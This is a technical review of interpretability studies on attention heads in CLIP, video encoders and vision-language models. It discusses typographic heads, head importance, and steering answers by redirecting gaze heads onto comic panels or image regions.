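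The models became much worse at reading text in images. ViT-B's accuracy at picking the word in an image from a short list dropped from 55.5% to 25.0%, and the other models lost between 8 and 30 points on such tests. On ordinary object recognition, the largest loss was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on types of aircraft. This selective loss is good evidence that the heads carry information about text.

Hufe and colleagues also changed only the attention in these heads. They set the class token's weight on itself to a chosen value α and scaled its weights on the patches to sum to 1 − α. The higher α was, the less influence the misleading text had. The model therefore depends on the information these heads take from the image patches. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the text patches, as blocking only those patches would, because α changes the weights on all patches by the same factor.

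The class token's weight on itself seems to work as a switch. In the ViT-B head with the highest score, the class token attended mostly to itself when the image had no text, and more to the patches when the image had text. When an image with added text was compared with one without, this head's total attention to the patches was higher for the image with added text 88.7% of the time. Some of the exceptions had watermarks or copyright notices, which are also text. The selection score divides by total attention to the patches, so it discards this information.

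The study doesn't show how often heads that attend to text matter to the output. The search skipped heads whose removal didn't help, regardless of how much they attended to the text. The researchers also don't compare the selected heads with random ones, though a follow-up does.

### From attention to attribution

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, object that a head can attend strongly to a text patch and still pass on something other than the text. To see what each head in the last fifth of the layers writes, they trained a sparse dictionary on its output. The dictionary describes any output as a combination of a few learned features, such as one for ducks or one for printed letters, drawn from a large set.

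They then calculated how much each patch supports a feature:

attributionⱼ = aⱼ (gⱼ − Σₘ aₘgₘ)

Here gⱼ measures how far the value vector of token j points in the feature's direction, and the sum is the weighted average of gⱼ over all the tokens that the head reads. Attribution is positive if more attention to the patch would strengthen the feature. In the earlier example of a head that reads a wall, a dog's ear and a cat's tail, the projections on "dog" had a weighted average of 0.57. The ear had a weight of 0.2 and a projection of 3, so its attribution for the feature "dog" would be 0.2 × (3 − 0.57) = 0.49. The wall would get −0.33 and the tail −0.16, so the attribution map would highlight only the ear.

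Liu and colleagues compared attention and attribution maps on an image of a boar next to a neon sign that reads "cauliflower". In two of the selected ViT-B heads, the attention maps also highlighted distracting regions, while the attribution maps picked out the sign. But in a second image, the attribution map for one of these heads did not highlight the word "pot" on a sticky note attached to a melon. A third head's attribution map highlighted "pot" but only partly covered "cauliflower". Two images are too few to show how often attribution is better.

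In a larger test of head rankings, the researchers suppressed each late-layer head alone and measured how much better the model then recognised objects in images with misleading text. They correlated this effect with several scores that don't require removing any heads.

| Score | Rank correlation with effect, ViT-B | Rank correlation with effect, ViT-H |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution on text, using the dictionary | 0.57 | 0.35 |
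| Share of attribution on text, without a dictionary | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Clarity Score | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The Clarity Score doesn't depend on where a head attends. It measures the similarity among the images that activate a feature most. Images that activate a duck feature all show ducks, while those that activate a text feature may have only print in common, so heads with many text features get low scores. A head's output therefore predicted its effect at least as well as where its information came from did, and even the best score left much of the variation in ViT-H unexplained. The comparison didn't include a ranking by attention weight alone, so it doesn't show how much worse an attention map would do.

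Some of ViT-B's "text" heads may simply attend to borders, the same problem raised by the fixed text position in *Dyslexify*. To calculate attribution, Liu and colleagues shrink each photograph and print words in the strip this leaves along one side. When they replaced the words with scrambled letters, the ranking of ViT-B's heads hardly changed (correlation 0.98), so the heads respond to the look of print, readable or not. But even with a blank or plain strip, the ranking correlated with the heads' effects at about 0.55, almost as well as with real words. In ViT-H, rankings from strips without letters predicted the effects much less well, with correlations of 0.175 at most.

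For the main intervention, Liu and colleagues moved all of the class token's attention in the selected heads onto itself. With heads chosen by the Clarity Score, this raised object recognition on ImageNet-100 photographs with added text by 12.8 to 23.3 points, depending on the model. For comparison, they tested 20 random sets of heads per model, each with the same number of heads from the same late layers. The average effect of a random set ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9 across models. The selected heads gave a larger gain than the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG.

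Random sets were also more harmful on ordinary images, with average drops of 3.9 to 11.6 points, compared with at most 3.3 for the selected text heads. The text heads therefore contribute unusually little to recognising objects compared with other late heads.

The same approach gave mixed results for the image encoders inside VLMs, which pass all their patch tokens to the language backbone. The researchers set the selected heads' whole output to zero and asked multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, correct answers on the easiest set rose from 2,349 to 2,416 out of 3,166. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy rose by about one point, but zeroing random heads from the same layers worked equally well on two of the three sets.

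In InternVL3.5-8B, one selected head had a feature that responded to typewriter keys, keyboard keys, engraved bottles and stamped metal, as a lettering detector would. Yet removing the selected heads never changed the number of correct answers by more than three. Liu and colleagues suspect that this encoder has no localised text circuit, because their method also picked different heads after they retrained the dictionaries. Another explanation is that other heads might carry the same information, and removing a single group of heads can't show which explanation is right.

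### Heads whose removal improves results

The CLIP experiments show that a head can affect the output and still harm performance on a particular task. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, looked for harmful heads without first checking what each head attends to. They tested every head in the image encoder of a ViT-B version of Chinese-CLIP on the task of finding the photograph that matches a caption.

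To suppress a head, they multiplied all its attention weights on image tokens by 0.1 and rescaled each token's weights to sum to 1. A token with 0.8 of its weight on the image and 0.2 on the class token ends up with 0.29 on the image and 0.71 on the class token, but a token that starts with 0.99 on the image keeps 0.91 there. The method barely changes heads that give the class token almost no weight, so a small effect from suppressing such a head is weak evidence that the head is unimportant.

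The unmodified model had a mean recall of 79.9%. This is the share of captions for which the right photograph was among the model's first 1, 5 or 10 choices, averaged over the three cutoffs. Suppressing the most harmful head raised recall to 81.1%, and suppressing every individually harmful head raised it to 82.5%. The five most harmful heads were all in late layers. On new images, where the unmodified model scored 81.1%, suppressing the same combination of heads still raised recall to 82.6%. The gain was 1.5 points instead of 2.6, so part of the original gain came from choosing the heads on the first set of images.

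Lin and colleagues chose these heads by their effect, so the result doesn't show where the harmful heads look. It does show that a head can be important without being useful. A head that attends to the right object might still push the image's vector away from the right caption.

Whether a head is harmful also depends on the images. In a further experiment, an automatic search used 1,000 captioned photographs to choose which heads to suppress in an OpenCLIP model. Suppressing those heads raised the share of correct first choices from 74.8% to 77.4% on a different set of natural images, but lowered it from 17.1% to 14.6% on non-natural images.

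### What predicts a head's importance?

In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) measured head importance on a larger scale, in four video encoders: V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2. Each has 384 heads (24 layers of 16) and divides a clip into patches in both space and time.

Because redundancy can hide the effect of a single head, the researchers removed a random 25% of heads, 96 at a time, in 3,000 trials. In each trial they used mean ablation, trained a new linear classifier on what the encoder produced and recorded the drop in accuracy. A head's importance is

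I(h) = average accuracy drop over the trials in which head h was removed

Each head was removed in about 750 trials. Because a new classifier was trained after each removal, the measure shows whether the encoder's output still contains the information in an easily readable form. A classifier trained before the removal might have lost more accuracy.

The researchers ranked the heads by their importance for recognising ten kinds of action, such as folding or pouring. They then removed the top 96 heads and tested the model on that task and three others: recognising activities with instruments, telling whether an object moved left or right, and telling whether an action succeeded.

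| Encoder | Action | Instruments | Direction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | −34.3 | −30.6 | −31.1 | −19.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −27.9 | −26.6 | −20.7 | −16.1 |
| VideoMAE | −25.7 | −51.6 | −10.0 | −11.8 |
| VideoMAE V2 | −23.9 | −11.1 | −8.9 | −6.1 |

The figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points. Removing the 96 least important heads instead left accuracy unchanged or improved it in every case but one. Importance therefore carries over between tasks, to an extent that depends on the encoder. Separate rankings of the heads for actions and instruments correlated at 0.61 in V-JEPA but only 0.17 in VideoMAE V2. The top 96 heads for each task shared 57 heads in V-JEPA and 34 in VideoMAE V2, compared with 24 expected by chance.

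If a head matters for all four tasks, its importance is unlikely to come from finding the relevant region for just one of them. Yang and colleagues suggest a more general role. When they kept only the more important half of V-JEPA's heads, the encoder's representations of different videos stayed distinct, but when they kept only the less important half, the representations became much more alike.

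Next, they tried to predict each head's importance in V-JEPA from ten measurable properties, covering the range and structure of its attention, the size of its effect on the tokens and its position in the network. They called the correlations between predicted and actual rankings "modest" for heads not used in fitting, and adding more than about seven properties hardly helped.

The best predictor of a head's importance was how much the tokens changed when the head was removed, measured after the MLP in the same layer, but its rank correlation with importance was only 0.21. Measured just before the MLP, the change had almost no relation to importance (0.05), so the size of a head's output is by itself a poor predictor of its importance. When the researchers removed a layer's MLP, the order of importance among that layer's heads changed substantially.

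Heads that attend to nearby patches, in space and in time, also tended to be more important than heads that attend to distant ones. But attention distance measures how far attention reaches, whereas a gaze score would measure whether it lands on a relevant region, such as the hand that folds the paper. The study therefore doesn't test whether gaze-like heads are important, though it shows that general features of an attention pattern only weakly predict a head's importance.

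Short-range heads mattered even more as a group than their individual ranks suggested. Removing the 96 heads with the shortest spatial attention distance lowered V-JEPA's accuracy on actions by 43.6 points, while removing the 96 with the highest individual importance lowered it by 34.3. The researchers attribute this to short steps adding up over many layers. When they slightly changed a token in the centre of the frame, the response at the edges in the late layers was stronger with only the short-range half of the heads than with only the long-range half. V-JEPA therefore depends heavily on heads in which every patch attends to its neighbours, even though such heads would never look gaze-like on a map.

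### Attention as routing

Attention weights can also matter by moving information between patches in the same way whatever the image shows. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving each removed head a fixed attention pattern, made by averaging its weights over all pairs of patches separated by the same distance and direction. The weights then no longer depended on the video, although the values still did.

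The fixed patterns recovered 56% of the lost accuracy for the 96 most spatially local heads and 75% for the 96 most local in time, so more than half of what these groups contribute doesn't require attention to follow anything in the scene. The fixed patterns recovered only 27% for the 96 heads with the highest individual importance. Those heads may depend more on attention that adapts to the content. But a pattern based on relative position also can't reproduce a constant preference for one part of the frame, so not all of the remaining 73% is evidence of adaptation.

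In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024), Li, Tian and colleagues trained a new ViT from scratch but replaced its attention weights with those that a pretrained teacher produced for the same image. The student had to learn its own values and MLPs, yet it recovered much of the accuracy that pretraining had given the teacher. The full set of attention patterns is therefore useful for learning. The result doesn't show that maps outlining the object are the useful part, because the student received the patterns of every head and every token, including those that nobody would call gaze-like.

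Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, approached routing from the other side by making it expensive. Murphy trained small ViTs, with 12 layers of three heads, on ImageNet-100. Each head's output had to pass through a noisy channel before it reached the residual stream, and the training objective included a penalty for the information sent:

loss = classification error + β × information sent by all heads

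With a high β, the model learns to send very little information between patches. The models had no class token and classified each image from the average of its patch tokens, so they still worked when no information could pass between patches.

Without attention, the model reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary ViT of the same size. Its patches often predicted more than 50 different classes in a single image, but their average prediction was usually right. Accuracy rose by one to two points when the heads sent about one nat (1.4 bits) of information for every ten patches, and by about two more at one nat per patch. At these low levels, only a small fraction of patches received much information.

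Murphy's method also maps how much information each head writes into each patch. This map is more direct evidence than an attention map that a head moves information, but the measurements apply only to models trained with the penalty. The nine-point gap may also underestimate how much a standard ViT would lose without attention, because Murphy's attention-free model had learned to classify images without it.

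## In vision-language models, does redirecting attention change the answer?

Redirecting attention clearly changed the answer in seven of the ten VLMs that Gandikota and Bau tested. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they forced 100 of the 1,152 heads to attend to one panel of a six-panel comic strip. The model's answer then described that panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Unlike removing a head, redirecting its attention links the change in the answer to a region that the researcher chose.

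### Heads that move along the strip

A comic strip runs from left to right, so it is easy to tell where a model should attend when it describes a given panel. Before looking for individual heads, Gandikota and Bau looked for the layers where reading order has an effect. They printed a random letter on each panel and asked the model for the letter on a particular panel, with and without the instruction "Read the comic in reverse". For each layer, they subtracted the activations without the instruction from those with it and averaged the difference over 500 pairs of runs. They then added this vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model answered the question without the instruction. This made the model count panels from the right only in layers 20 to 28, and at layer 21 it worked in 97.0% of cases.

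A single vector of this kind can't explain how the model finds, say, panel 4. The researchers calculated a vector for each of the 720 possible orders of six panels, but only the one for the reverse order worked well, with 91.3% accuracy compared with about 40% for the others. Yet the model followed all 720 orders perfectly when the prompt stated them. Something more flexible has to select the panels, so the researchers next examined the attention heads.

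Most of the top 100 heads by gaze score, the average attention weight on the panel in question, were in layers 20 to 28.

The gaze score comes from questions about particular panels. To see what the heads do without such a question, the researchers asked the model to describe the panels in order. At every generated token, they measured each head's attention to each panel, corrected for the length of the value vectors using the method of Kobayashi and colleagues. While the model described panel 1, the top 100 heads attended mostly to panel 1. Their attention shifted to panel 2 within a few tokens of the text moving there. Plotted against the text, the attention forms a staircase with six steps. The staircase ran the other way when the prompt asked for the panels in reverse order, so these heads don't simply scan from left to right. A hundred random heads from outside the set showed no steps.

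The heads could still be following a choice that other parts of the model have already made.

### Forcing the heads onto one panel

To test whether the heads control the answer, Gandikota and Bau redirected them to a target panel by adding a bias (δ) of 10,000 to their attention scores. They used 500 new strips from an image generator, which they instructed not to include text in the panels or repeat a place, object or action, so an answer about one panel would rarely fit another.

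The question, "What is the main action or event happening in this comic strip?", mentioned no panel. The researchers forced the heads to attend to each panel in turn, which gave 3,000 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet, was then given the strip and each answer and selected the panel that best fit the answer. Incoherent answers counted as misses.

For one strip, the model's ordinary answer was "A dog goes on a multi-day camping adventure." When the heads' attention was redirected to panel 4, it answered "A dog chasing butterflies", and when it was redirected to panel 6, "A campfire". In a second task, the question referred to "this panel" without saying which one, and the answer described the target panel in 79.4% of cases.

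The table shows how often the answer to the first question described the target panel, depending on how many heads the researchers redirected and how they chose them. Image Heads are those with unusually high total attention to the image, and Localization Heads are those with compact attention maps.

| Heads redirected | Chosen by gaze score | Image Heads | Localization Heads | Random other heads |
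|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 10.0% | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 63.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 69.0% | 60.2% | 14.6% |
| 150 | 75.6% | 60.8% | 59.5% | 13.8% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 58.2% | 58.8% | 13.5% |

How heads are chosen matters most when only a few are used. Ten Image Heads did no better than ten random heads, while the ten heads with the highest gaze scores steered nearly half of the answers. A head that attends strongly to the image is therefore a poor candidate for steering unless its attention also shifts with the question. The averaging in the reimplemented Localization criteria may put that method at a disadvantage.

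Redirecting all 1,152 heads lowered the success rate to 0.9%, and most of the output was gibberish, probably because such a strong bias also draws the heads' attention away from text. If no head attends to the text, the model can't use the question or the words it has already written. The same side effect may explain why accuracy falls when more than 100 heads are redirected, as the larger sets start to include heads that the model needs to write fluently.

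### How strong does the push have to be?

The researchers repeated the test with smaller biases on the same 100 heads.

| Bias δ | Answers that described the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2% |
| 10 | 79.8% |
| 100 | 79.8% |
| 1,000 | 76.8% |
| 10,000 | 83.1% |

A bias of 1 shifts attention moderately. For example, a head with 0.20 of its attention weight on text, 0.10 on the target and 0.70 on the other panels would move to about 0.37 on the target and 0.35 on the other panels. A bias of this size was enough to steer a third of the answers.

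The largest bias probably also erases differences in the head's attention within the panel. The experiments used the bfloat16 number format, in which neighbouring values near 10,000 are 64 apart. If the software adds the bias in that format, scores of 2 and 7 are both rounded away, and every token in the target panel gets the same weight, so the head outputs a plain average of the panel. At a bias of 10, the rounding is fine enough to preserve most of the head's own pattern, yet the success rate is about the same. Which panel the head attends to therefore seems to matter much more than where it attends within that panel, at least for a question that a few words can answer.

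The biases in the last four rows each move practically all of a typical head's weight to the target, but their success rates differ by up to six points. That spread gives a sense of how much the result varies for incidental reasons.

The wording of the question made a larger difference. The success rate was only 64.7% with "Describe this comic briefly", and the other three alternatives fell between that and the 83.1% for the original wording. Random heads never exceeded 16.2% with any of the five wordings. The effect is large throughout, but 83.1% is the highest value from three sweeps on the same test strips, which varied the number of heads, the size of the bias and the wording. A new question or new strips would probably give a somewhat lower figure.

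### What the control heads show

The random heads scored 14.6%, close to the 16.7% expected by chance, and Gandikota and Bau conclude that redirecting them fails. But heads with no effect would score 0%, not chance, because the researchers counted an answer as a miss, without consulting the judge, if it was nearly identical to the model's ordinary answer (a word overlap above 0.9).

The 14.6% could reflect general disruption, if redirecting random heads changed 88% of the answers and these matched the target no more often than chance. It could also reflect weak steering, if only 29% of the answers changed and half of those described the target. The share of answers that changed would distinguish between the two.

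The rule can also count successful steering as a miss. For a strip about a cat that finds a treasure map, the model described panel 1 without steering, and it gave the same answer when the heads were directed to panel 1. If a model described panel 1 by default on every strip, even perfect redirection would score at most 83.3%.

The researchers drew the control heads at random from layers 20 to 35, excluding the top 100. Because most of the top 100 are in layers 20 to 28, roughly half of the controls must come from layers 29 to 35, so the controls don't match the tested heads layer by layer.

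When the researchers instead drew controls from heads in any layer with gaze scores below the median, the success rate rose to 38.6%. That is more than twice the chance level, although these heads normally hardly attend to the panel in question. One explanation is that the pool includes many heads in early layers, and making those heads attend to panel 4 could put its content into the text tokens well before the later heads read the image. When the researchers used only the heads with the lowest gaze scores as controls, the rate fell back to 14.7%.

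Other heads can also steer the answer somewhat, but the top 100 gaze-like heads outperform the strongest controls by 44.5 points and the usual controls by 68.5.

It's also unclear whether the redirected heads pass on the panel's content or only its location, since either would make the answer describe the target.

### Switching panels in the middle of a description

If the heads control which panel the model describes, redirecting their attention partway through a description should make the model switch panels. Gandikota and Bau had the model write 300 tokens about each strip and redirected the top 100 heads to a new panel every 50 tokens. For each strip, they used a random order of the six panels in which no panel kept its usual place.

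After a switch, the model generally finished its current description within a few tokens and began describing the new panel. It still numbered its descriptions 1, 2, 3, whichever panel it was describing. The researchers therefore suggest that the numbering and the choice of content depend on separate mechanisms. The text often got worse, with the model repeating whole sentences or naming the same few objects again and again.

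The order in which the model described the panels had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the schedule. For random heads the correlation was slightly negative, because the model kept to its usual left-to-right order.

As a check, the researchers gave a second judge all six segments of each text at once, without the schedule, and asked which panel each segment mainly described.

| | Redirecting the top 100 heads | Redirecting random heads |
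|---|---|---|
| Segments that matched the schedule | 71.1% | 16.4% |
| Correlation with the schedule | 0.589 | −0.140 |
| Correlation with left-to-right order | 0.259 | 0.983 |

Gandikota and Bau added this check partly because the first judge was strict about segments that began by finishing the previous panel's description. The correlation was lower with the second judge, at 0.589, although a more lenient judge might be expected to find a closer match. This is the safer estimate because the schedule couldn't influence the second judge.

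The last row shows that the model still partly followed its usual order. In a random order where none of N panels keeps its place, the expected rank correlation with the original order is −1/(N − 1), or −0.20 for six panels. A perfectly steered model would therefore average about −0.20, but this one averaged 0.259. The researchers conclude that the schedule replaces the left-to-right order, but it seems to do so only partly.

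Steering during generation also works with a small model and few heads. Gandikota and Bau's demonstration runs Qwen3-VL-2B in a web browser and redirects ten heads to whichever panel is under the cursor.

### From comic panels to photographs

Photographs have no panel borders, and objects in them can be small or overlap. When Qwen3-VL-8B described a photograph of a room, the same 100 heads attended to the upper left as it mentioned an easel, the centre as it mentioned a plant and the upper right as it mentioned a globe. The heads tracked the object being described less precisely than in comics, but they did so consistently across the examples.

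For a larger test, Gandikota and Bau used 5,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection in which people have marked objects from 80 categories. They forced the heads' attention onto the box around one object and asked, "What is the main object in this part of the image?" without saying which part. Claude Sonnet judged whether the answer named the right kind of object.

| Object size | Objects tested | Top 100 heads | Random heads | Difference |
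|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 8,897 | 80.3% | 36.6% | 43.7 points |
| Medium | 12,569 | 76.2% | 19.4% | 56.8 points |
| Small | 1,986 | 61.7% | 18.6% | 43.1 points |
| All | 23,452 | 76.5% | 25.9% | 50.6 points |

Compared with random heads, the gain from steering was largest for medium-sized objects. The researchers say that steering works best on large objects, which did have the highest success rates, but a model is also most likely to name large objects anyway. If a bus fills half of the photograph, "bus" is a likely answer wherever the heads attend.

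Two features of the test inflate the success rates. The judge, unlike the one for the comic strips, was told which object was the target and only had to decide whether the answer fitted. An answer could also count as a success even if the heads had no effect, such as "a person" for a photograph of four people. Both problems also affect the random heads, so the difference between the two columns is more informative than either column alone.

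The result for small objects covers only the largest of them. The researchers left out boxes smaller than 750 pixels (about 27 by 27) because few image tokens cover them. This removed about four-fifths of the objects that COCO classifies as small.

### Ten models

Gandikota and Bau applied the same method to four sizes of Qwen3-VL and six other VLMs. For each model, they varied the number of heads and reported the best result.

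| Model | Heads at the best result | Chosen by gaze score | Random other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
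| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The share of heads needed ranges from about 2% in the smallest Qwen3-VL to 12% in the largest. With only 100 heads, the 32B model would have scored 32.5%, less than LLaVA-NeXT. Comparing models at a fixed number of heads would therefore be misleading.

In InternVL3.5-8B, small sets of the heads that best tracked the question, as measured by gaze score, steered the answer less well than random heads. With 25 heads, the chosen ones scored 14.0% and the random ones 29.7%. With 50, the figures were 36.0% and 40.7%. The chosen heads scored higher only in larger sets.

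The researchers describe LLaVA and Bunny as having no comparable gaze mechanism. The evidence for this is strongest in LLaVA-NeXT, where chosen heads beat random ones by less than nine points. In LLaVA-1.5-13B the difference was 25 points, not far below InternVL's 32, so that model may have a weaker gaze mechanism rather than none.

Bunny's score is hard to interpret. A model whose answers changed at random would have scored about 17%, but Bunny scored below chance at every number of heads, and 1.0% with 100 heads. Only 5% of its answers with 100 heads were incoherent, so most must have stayed the same or matched no panel. The researchers mention that stronger interventions made it refuse to answer.

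Distorted images may also contribute to the low scores. Several of these models normally crop a picture to a square, which would leave about one panel of a six-panel strip. The researchers instead squeezed the whole strip into a square, so each panel in LLaVA-1.5 is 56 pixels wide and 336 high. This change raised LLaVA-1.5's result with 100 heads from 17.8% to 24.7%. Squeezing can't fully explain the low scores, since InternVL3.5 had even fewer columns of image tokens per panel and still reached 62.7%, but some models may handle distorted pictures better than others.

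### Does a frozen vision encoder explain the failures?

Some developers freeze the vision encoder, leaving its weights unchanged while they train the rest of the VLM. Gandikota and Bau hypothesize that because a frozen encoder has usually learned to match whole images with captions, its tokens might be too similar across panels for a head to pick out one panel by its content or position. They list both LLaVA models and Bunny as having frozen encoders, while the encoders of Qwen2-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ovis continued to learn.

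They point to two observations in favour of this idea. Larger versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 did no better than smaller ones, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause. Ovis also started from an encoder trained on images and captions, so that kind of training doesn't by itself prevent steering. They acknowledge that the frozen models differ from the others in image resolution and language backbone, and call the explanation exploratory.

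However, one of the three supposedly frozen models, LLaVA-NeXT, has a trained vision encoder, and steering still hardly works in it. The model card that LLaVA (2024) released with LLaVA-NeXT lists the "full model", which includes the vision encoder, as trainable in the second stage of training. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning (2025)* also reports that fine-tuning changes all parameters in LLaVA-NeXT, but only the connector and the language model in LLaVA-1.5.

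This rules out the simple version of the hypothesis, that training the encoder is enough to produce steerable heads. Training might still be necessary, or LLaVA-NeXT's encoder may have changed too little during training. In a later experiment with the same kind of encoder, LLaVA (2024) trained the encoder at a tenth of the language model's learning rate.

Bunny and Ovis both use the SigLIP encoder, which was frozen in Bunny but not in Ovis, and their best results were 8.3% and 68.7%, respectively. This comparison looks more controlled, but the models differ in other ways that could contribute to the gap. According to *Ovis (2024)*, its training has three stages and includes a table of visual embeddings, which Bunny lacks. Ovis1.5-8B is also more than twice the size of Bunny-3B and has a different language model. The researchers note that a 2B version of InternVL3.5 reached 64.0%, so small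 models can be steerable, but this doesn't separate the effect of the encoder from that of the other differences.

*Efficient Multimodal Learning from Data-centric Perspective (2024)*, which introduced Bunny, reports an experiment that may make a better comparison possible. The developers trained a model with SigLIP and the language model Phi-2, the same two components as Bunny-3B, once with the encoder frozen during fine-tuning and once with it trainable. Anyone with both versions could calculate gaze scores and redirect the heads in each, with nearly everything else the same.

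Earlier evidence from LLaVA-1.5 also makes the hypothesis less likely. Although its encoder was frozen, Kang and colleagues could locate most named objects from the attention maps of just three heads in the 13B version. The image tokens must therefore have been distinct enough for heads to find objects in photographs.

A simpler possibility is that LLaVA and Bunny have trouble with the question used to find the heads. The question identifies a panel by position, such as "the fourth panel from the left", so the model has to count panels in a badly squeezed picture. If it can't, no head will track the requested panel, even if some heads would track a dog or a campfire when the model is asked about one. One could test this by asking the unmodified models about each panel and choosing heads with questions that name an object instead of a position.

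### Control without need

The top 100 heads normally put much of their attention weight on text or other panels, but the main experiment moves all of it to one panel in all 100 at once. Its success shows that these heads can determine what the model describes, but it doesn't show that they do so normally.

The questions also allowed the heads to influence which panel the model answered about, because one asked about the strip as a whole and the other about an unspecified panel. Forcing the heads to attend to panel 5 while asking about panel 2 would be a harder test, because the redirected attention would compete with an explicit instruction.

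Gandikota and Bau didn't block the heads from the image, so they didn't test whether the model needs those heads. When Gandikota and colleagues later blocked their 32 gaze heads in the letter task, most answers stayed correct.

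## Do heads chosen by where they look match heads chosen by their effect?

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the two methods agree on many heads, but choosing by attention misses others that affect the answer. Gandikota and colleagues used patching to find the heads whose queries determine which panel of a strip the model reads. Of the 32 heads they found, 23 are among the 100 Gaze Heads that Gandikota and Bau had picked by attention alone. Most of the heads that work out which panel to read, and most of those that pass on its location, are not among those 100.

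### A different letter for each kind of information

The search used the letter task, in which the model sees a strip of four panels and names the letter inside a given shape. The source and target images have the same four shapes in different orders, the two questions name different shapes, and all eight letters differ. For example:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
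| Target image, question about the star | star, A | circle, B | heart, C | square, D |
| Source image, question about the heart | circle, E | heart, F | square, G | star, H |

Without a patch, the target run gives A. After a patch, the answer shows what the copied activations contained:

- B means they contained a location. The source run answers from panel 2, and B is the target's letter there.
- C means they contained the request for a heart, which the model then looked up in the target image.
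- D means they contained the source's layout. The model still wants the star but goes to panel 4, where the source image has it.
- E means they replaced the content of panel 1, which the model was already reading.
- F means they contained the source's finished answer.

A drop in accuracy couldn't distinguish these cases. The researchers kept only pairs in which each possible outcome was a different letter and the model answered both questions correctly without a patch.

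They first copied the whole residual vector at the colon that ends the prompt, one layer at a time. Copying at layers up to 20 left the answer at A in at least 99.6% of cases. From layer 23 to 29 the answer tended to be B, most often at layer 24 (78.6%), and from layer 30 on it was F in at least 95% of cases. The model therefore represents the location at the colon several layers before the letter.

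To find the heads that use the location to fetch the letter, the researchers copied the query of each of the 1,152 heads at the colon, one head at a time, on 200 pairs. They ranked the heads by how much this patch raised the score for B relative to A. On 100 other pairs, they patched the top heads together in sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256. Their rule was to take the smallest set that moved the answer in at least 80% of cases, or the best set if none did. No set reached 80%, so they took the best one, which had 32 heads in layers 19 to 34, and tested it on 500 new pairs.

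### Overlap and effect

Of the 32 heads chosen by their effect, 23 are in the published top 100 by gaze score, compared with about three expected for a random set of 32. The published top 200 includes 29 of them. When Gandikota and colleagues measured the gaze score again on the letter task, using attention from the colon to the requested panel, 29 of the 32 were in the top 100, so nearly all the heads with this effect are gaze-like on the task where they have it.

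The attention ranking itself depends on the task. The rankings from comics and from letters share only 57 of their top 100 heads.

The next table compares the sets of heads by their effect. In the first test, the researchers copied the heads' queries and counted answers like B. In the second, they left the heads' attention weights unchanged, replaced the image values with the source's, and counted answers like E.

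| Heads | Queries copied | Image values copied |
|---|---|---|
| 32 chosen by patching | 74.0% | 93.7% |
| Published top 100, chosen by attention on comics | 64.2% | 50.0% |
| Published top 200 | 64.9% | 88.6% |
| Top 32 by attention on the letter task | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Top 100 by attention on the letter task | 65.3% | 93.4% |

The first two rows understate how well attention works for choosing heads, because the published heads came from a different task as well as a different method. When heads were ranked again using letters, 100 chosen by attention carried the letter about as well as the 32 chosen by patching. The 44-point gap in the second test therefore comes largely from the change of task. Patching still needs fewer heads, since the top 32 by attention reached only 64.8%.

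In the first test, a gap of about ten points remains whichever attention ranking is used. But the researchers had chosen the 32 heads using that same patch, which gave these heads an advantage even on new pairs. The second test is fairer because the researchers didn't use it to choose the heads.

The query patch failed in about a quarter of cases even with the best heads, and using larger sets of heads did no better. This may be because text tokens before the colon already carry information about the letter A, which then competes with B.

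### What attention to the panel misses

The model computes the location before it reaches the colon. Gandikota and colleagues use the term "binding heads" for the heads that match the requested shape to its panel. These heads write the panel's location into the token for the shape's name. When the researchers copied the outputs of 16 binding heads from the source run, the answer moved to the source's panel in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers.

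Relay heads then carry the location to the colon. When the researchers blocked 16 relay heads at the colon from attending to text, 7.8% of answers stayed correct, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads. A third group, the language heads, determines the language of the answer. When the researchers copied the outputs of 16 language heads from a run with a question in another language, the answer changed to that language in 95.3% of cases, but still named the same shape.

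| Heads | Number | In the published top 100 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the panel | 32 | 23 | 2.8 |
| Binding heads and two related heads | 18 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Relay heads | 16 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Language heads | 16 | 0 | 1.4 |

A random set of 18 heads would include three or more of the published heads about a fifth of the time. A random set of 16 would include four or more about 4% of the time. But 13 of the 16 relay heads are in layers 20 to 28, where most of the published heads are too, so we should expect some extra overlap. Four binding heads and four relay heads are also among the 32 that read the panel, since the same head can do different things at different tokens. That overlap alone could explain why a few binding and relay heads are on the published list.

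The gaze score misses the binding heads partly because it uses only the attention weights of the last prompt token, while these heads attend to relevant panels from the name of the shape. In a version of the task where four of six panels contained the requested shape, the 18 heads in the table put 79.6% of their image attention on those four panels. Those panels make up 67% of the strip, so even an attention map from the shape's name would show only a modest preference. Relay heads get the location from text tokens, so no attention map over the image could show that step.

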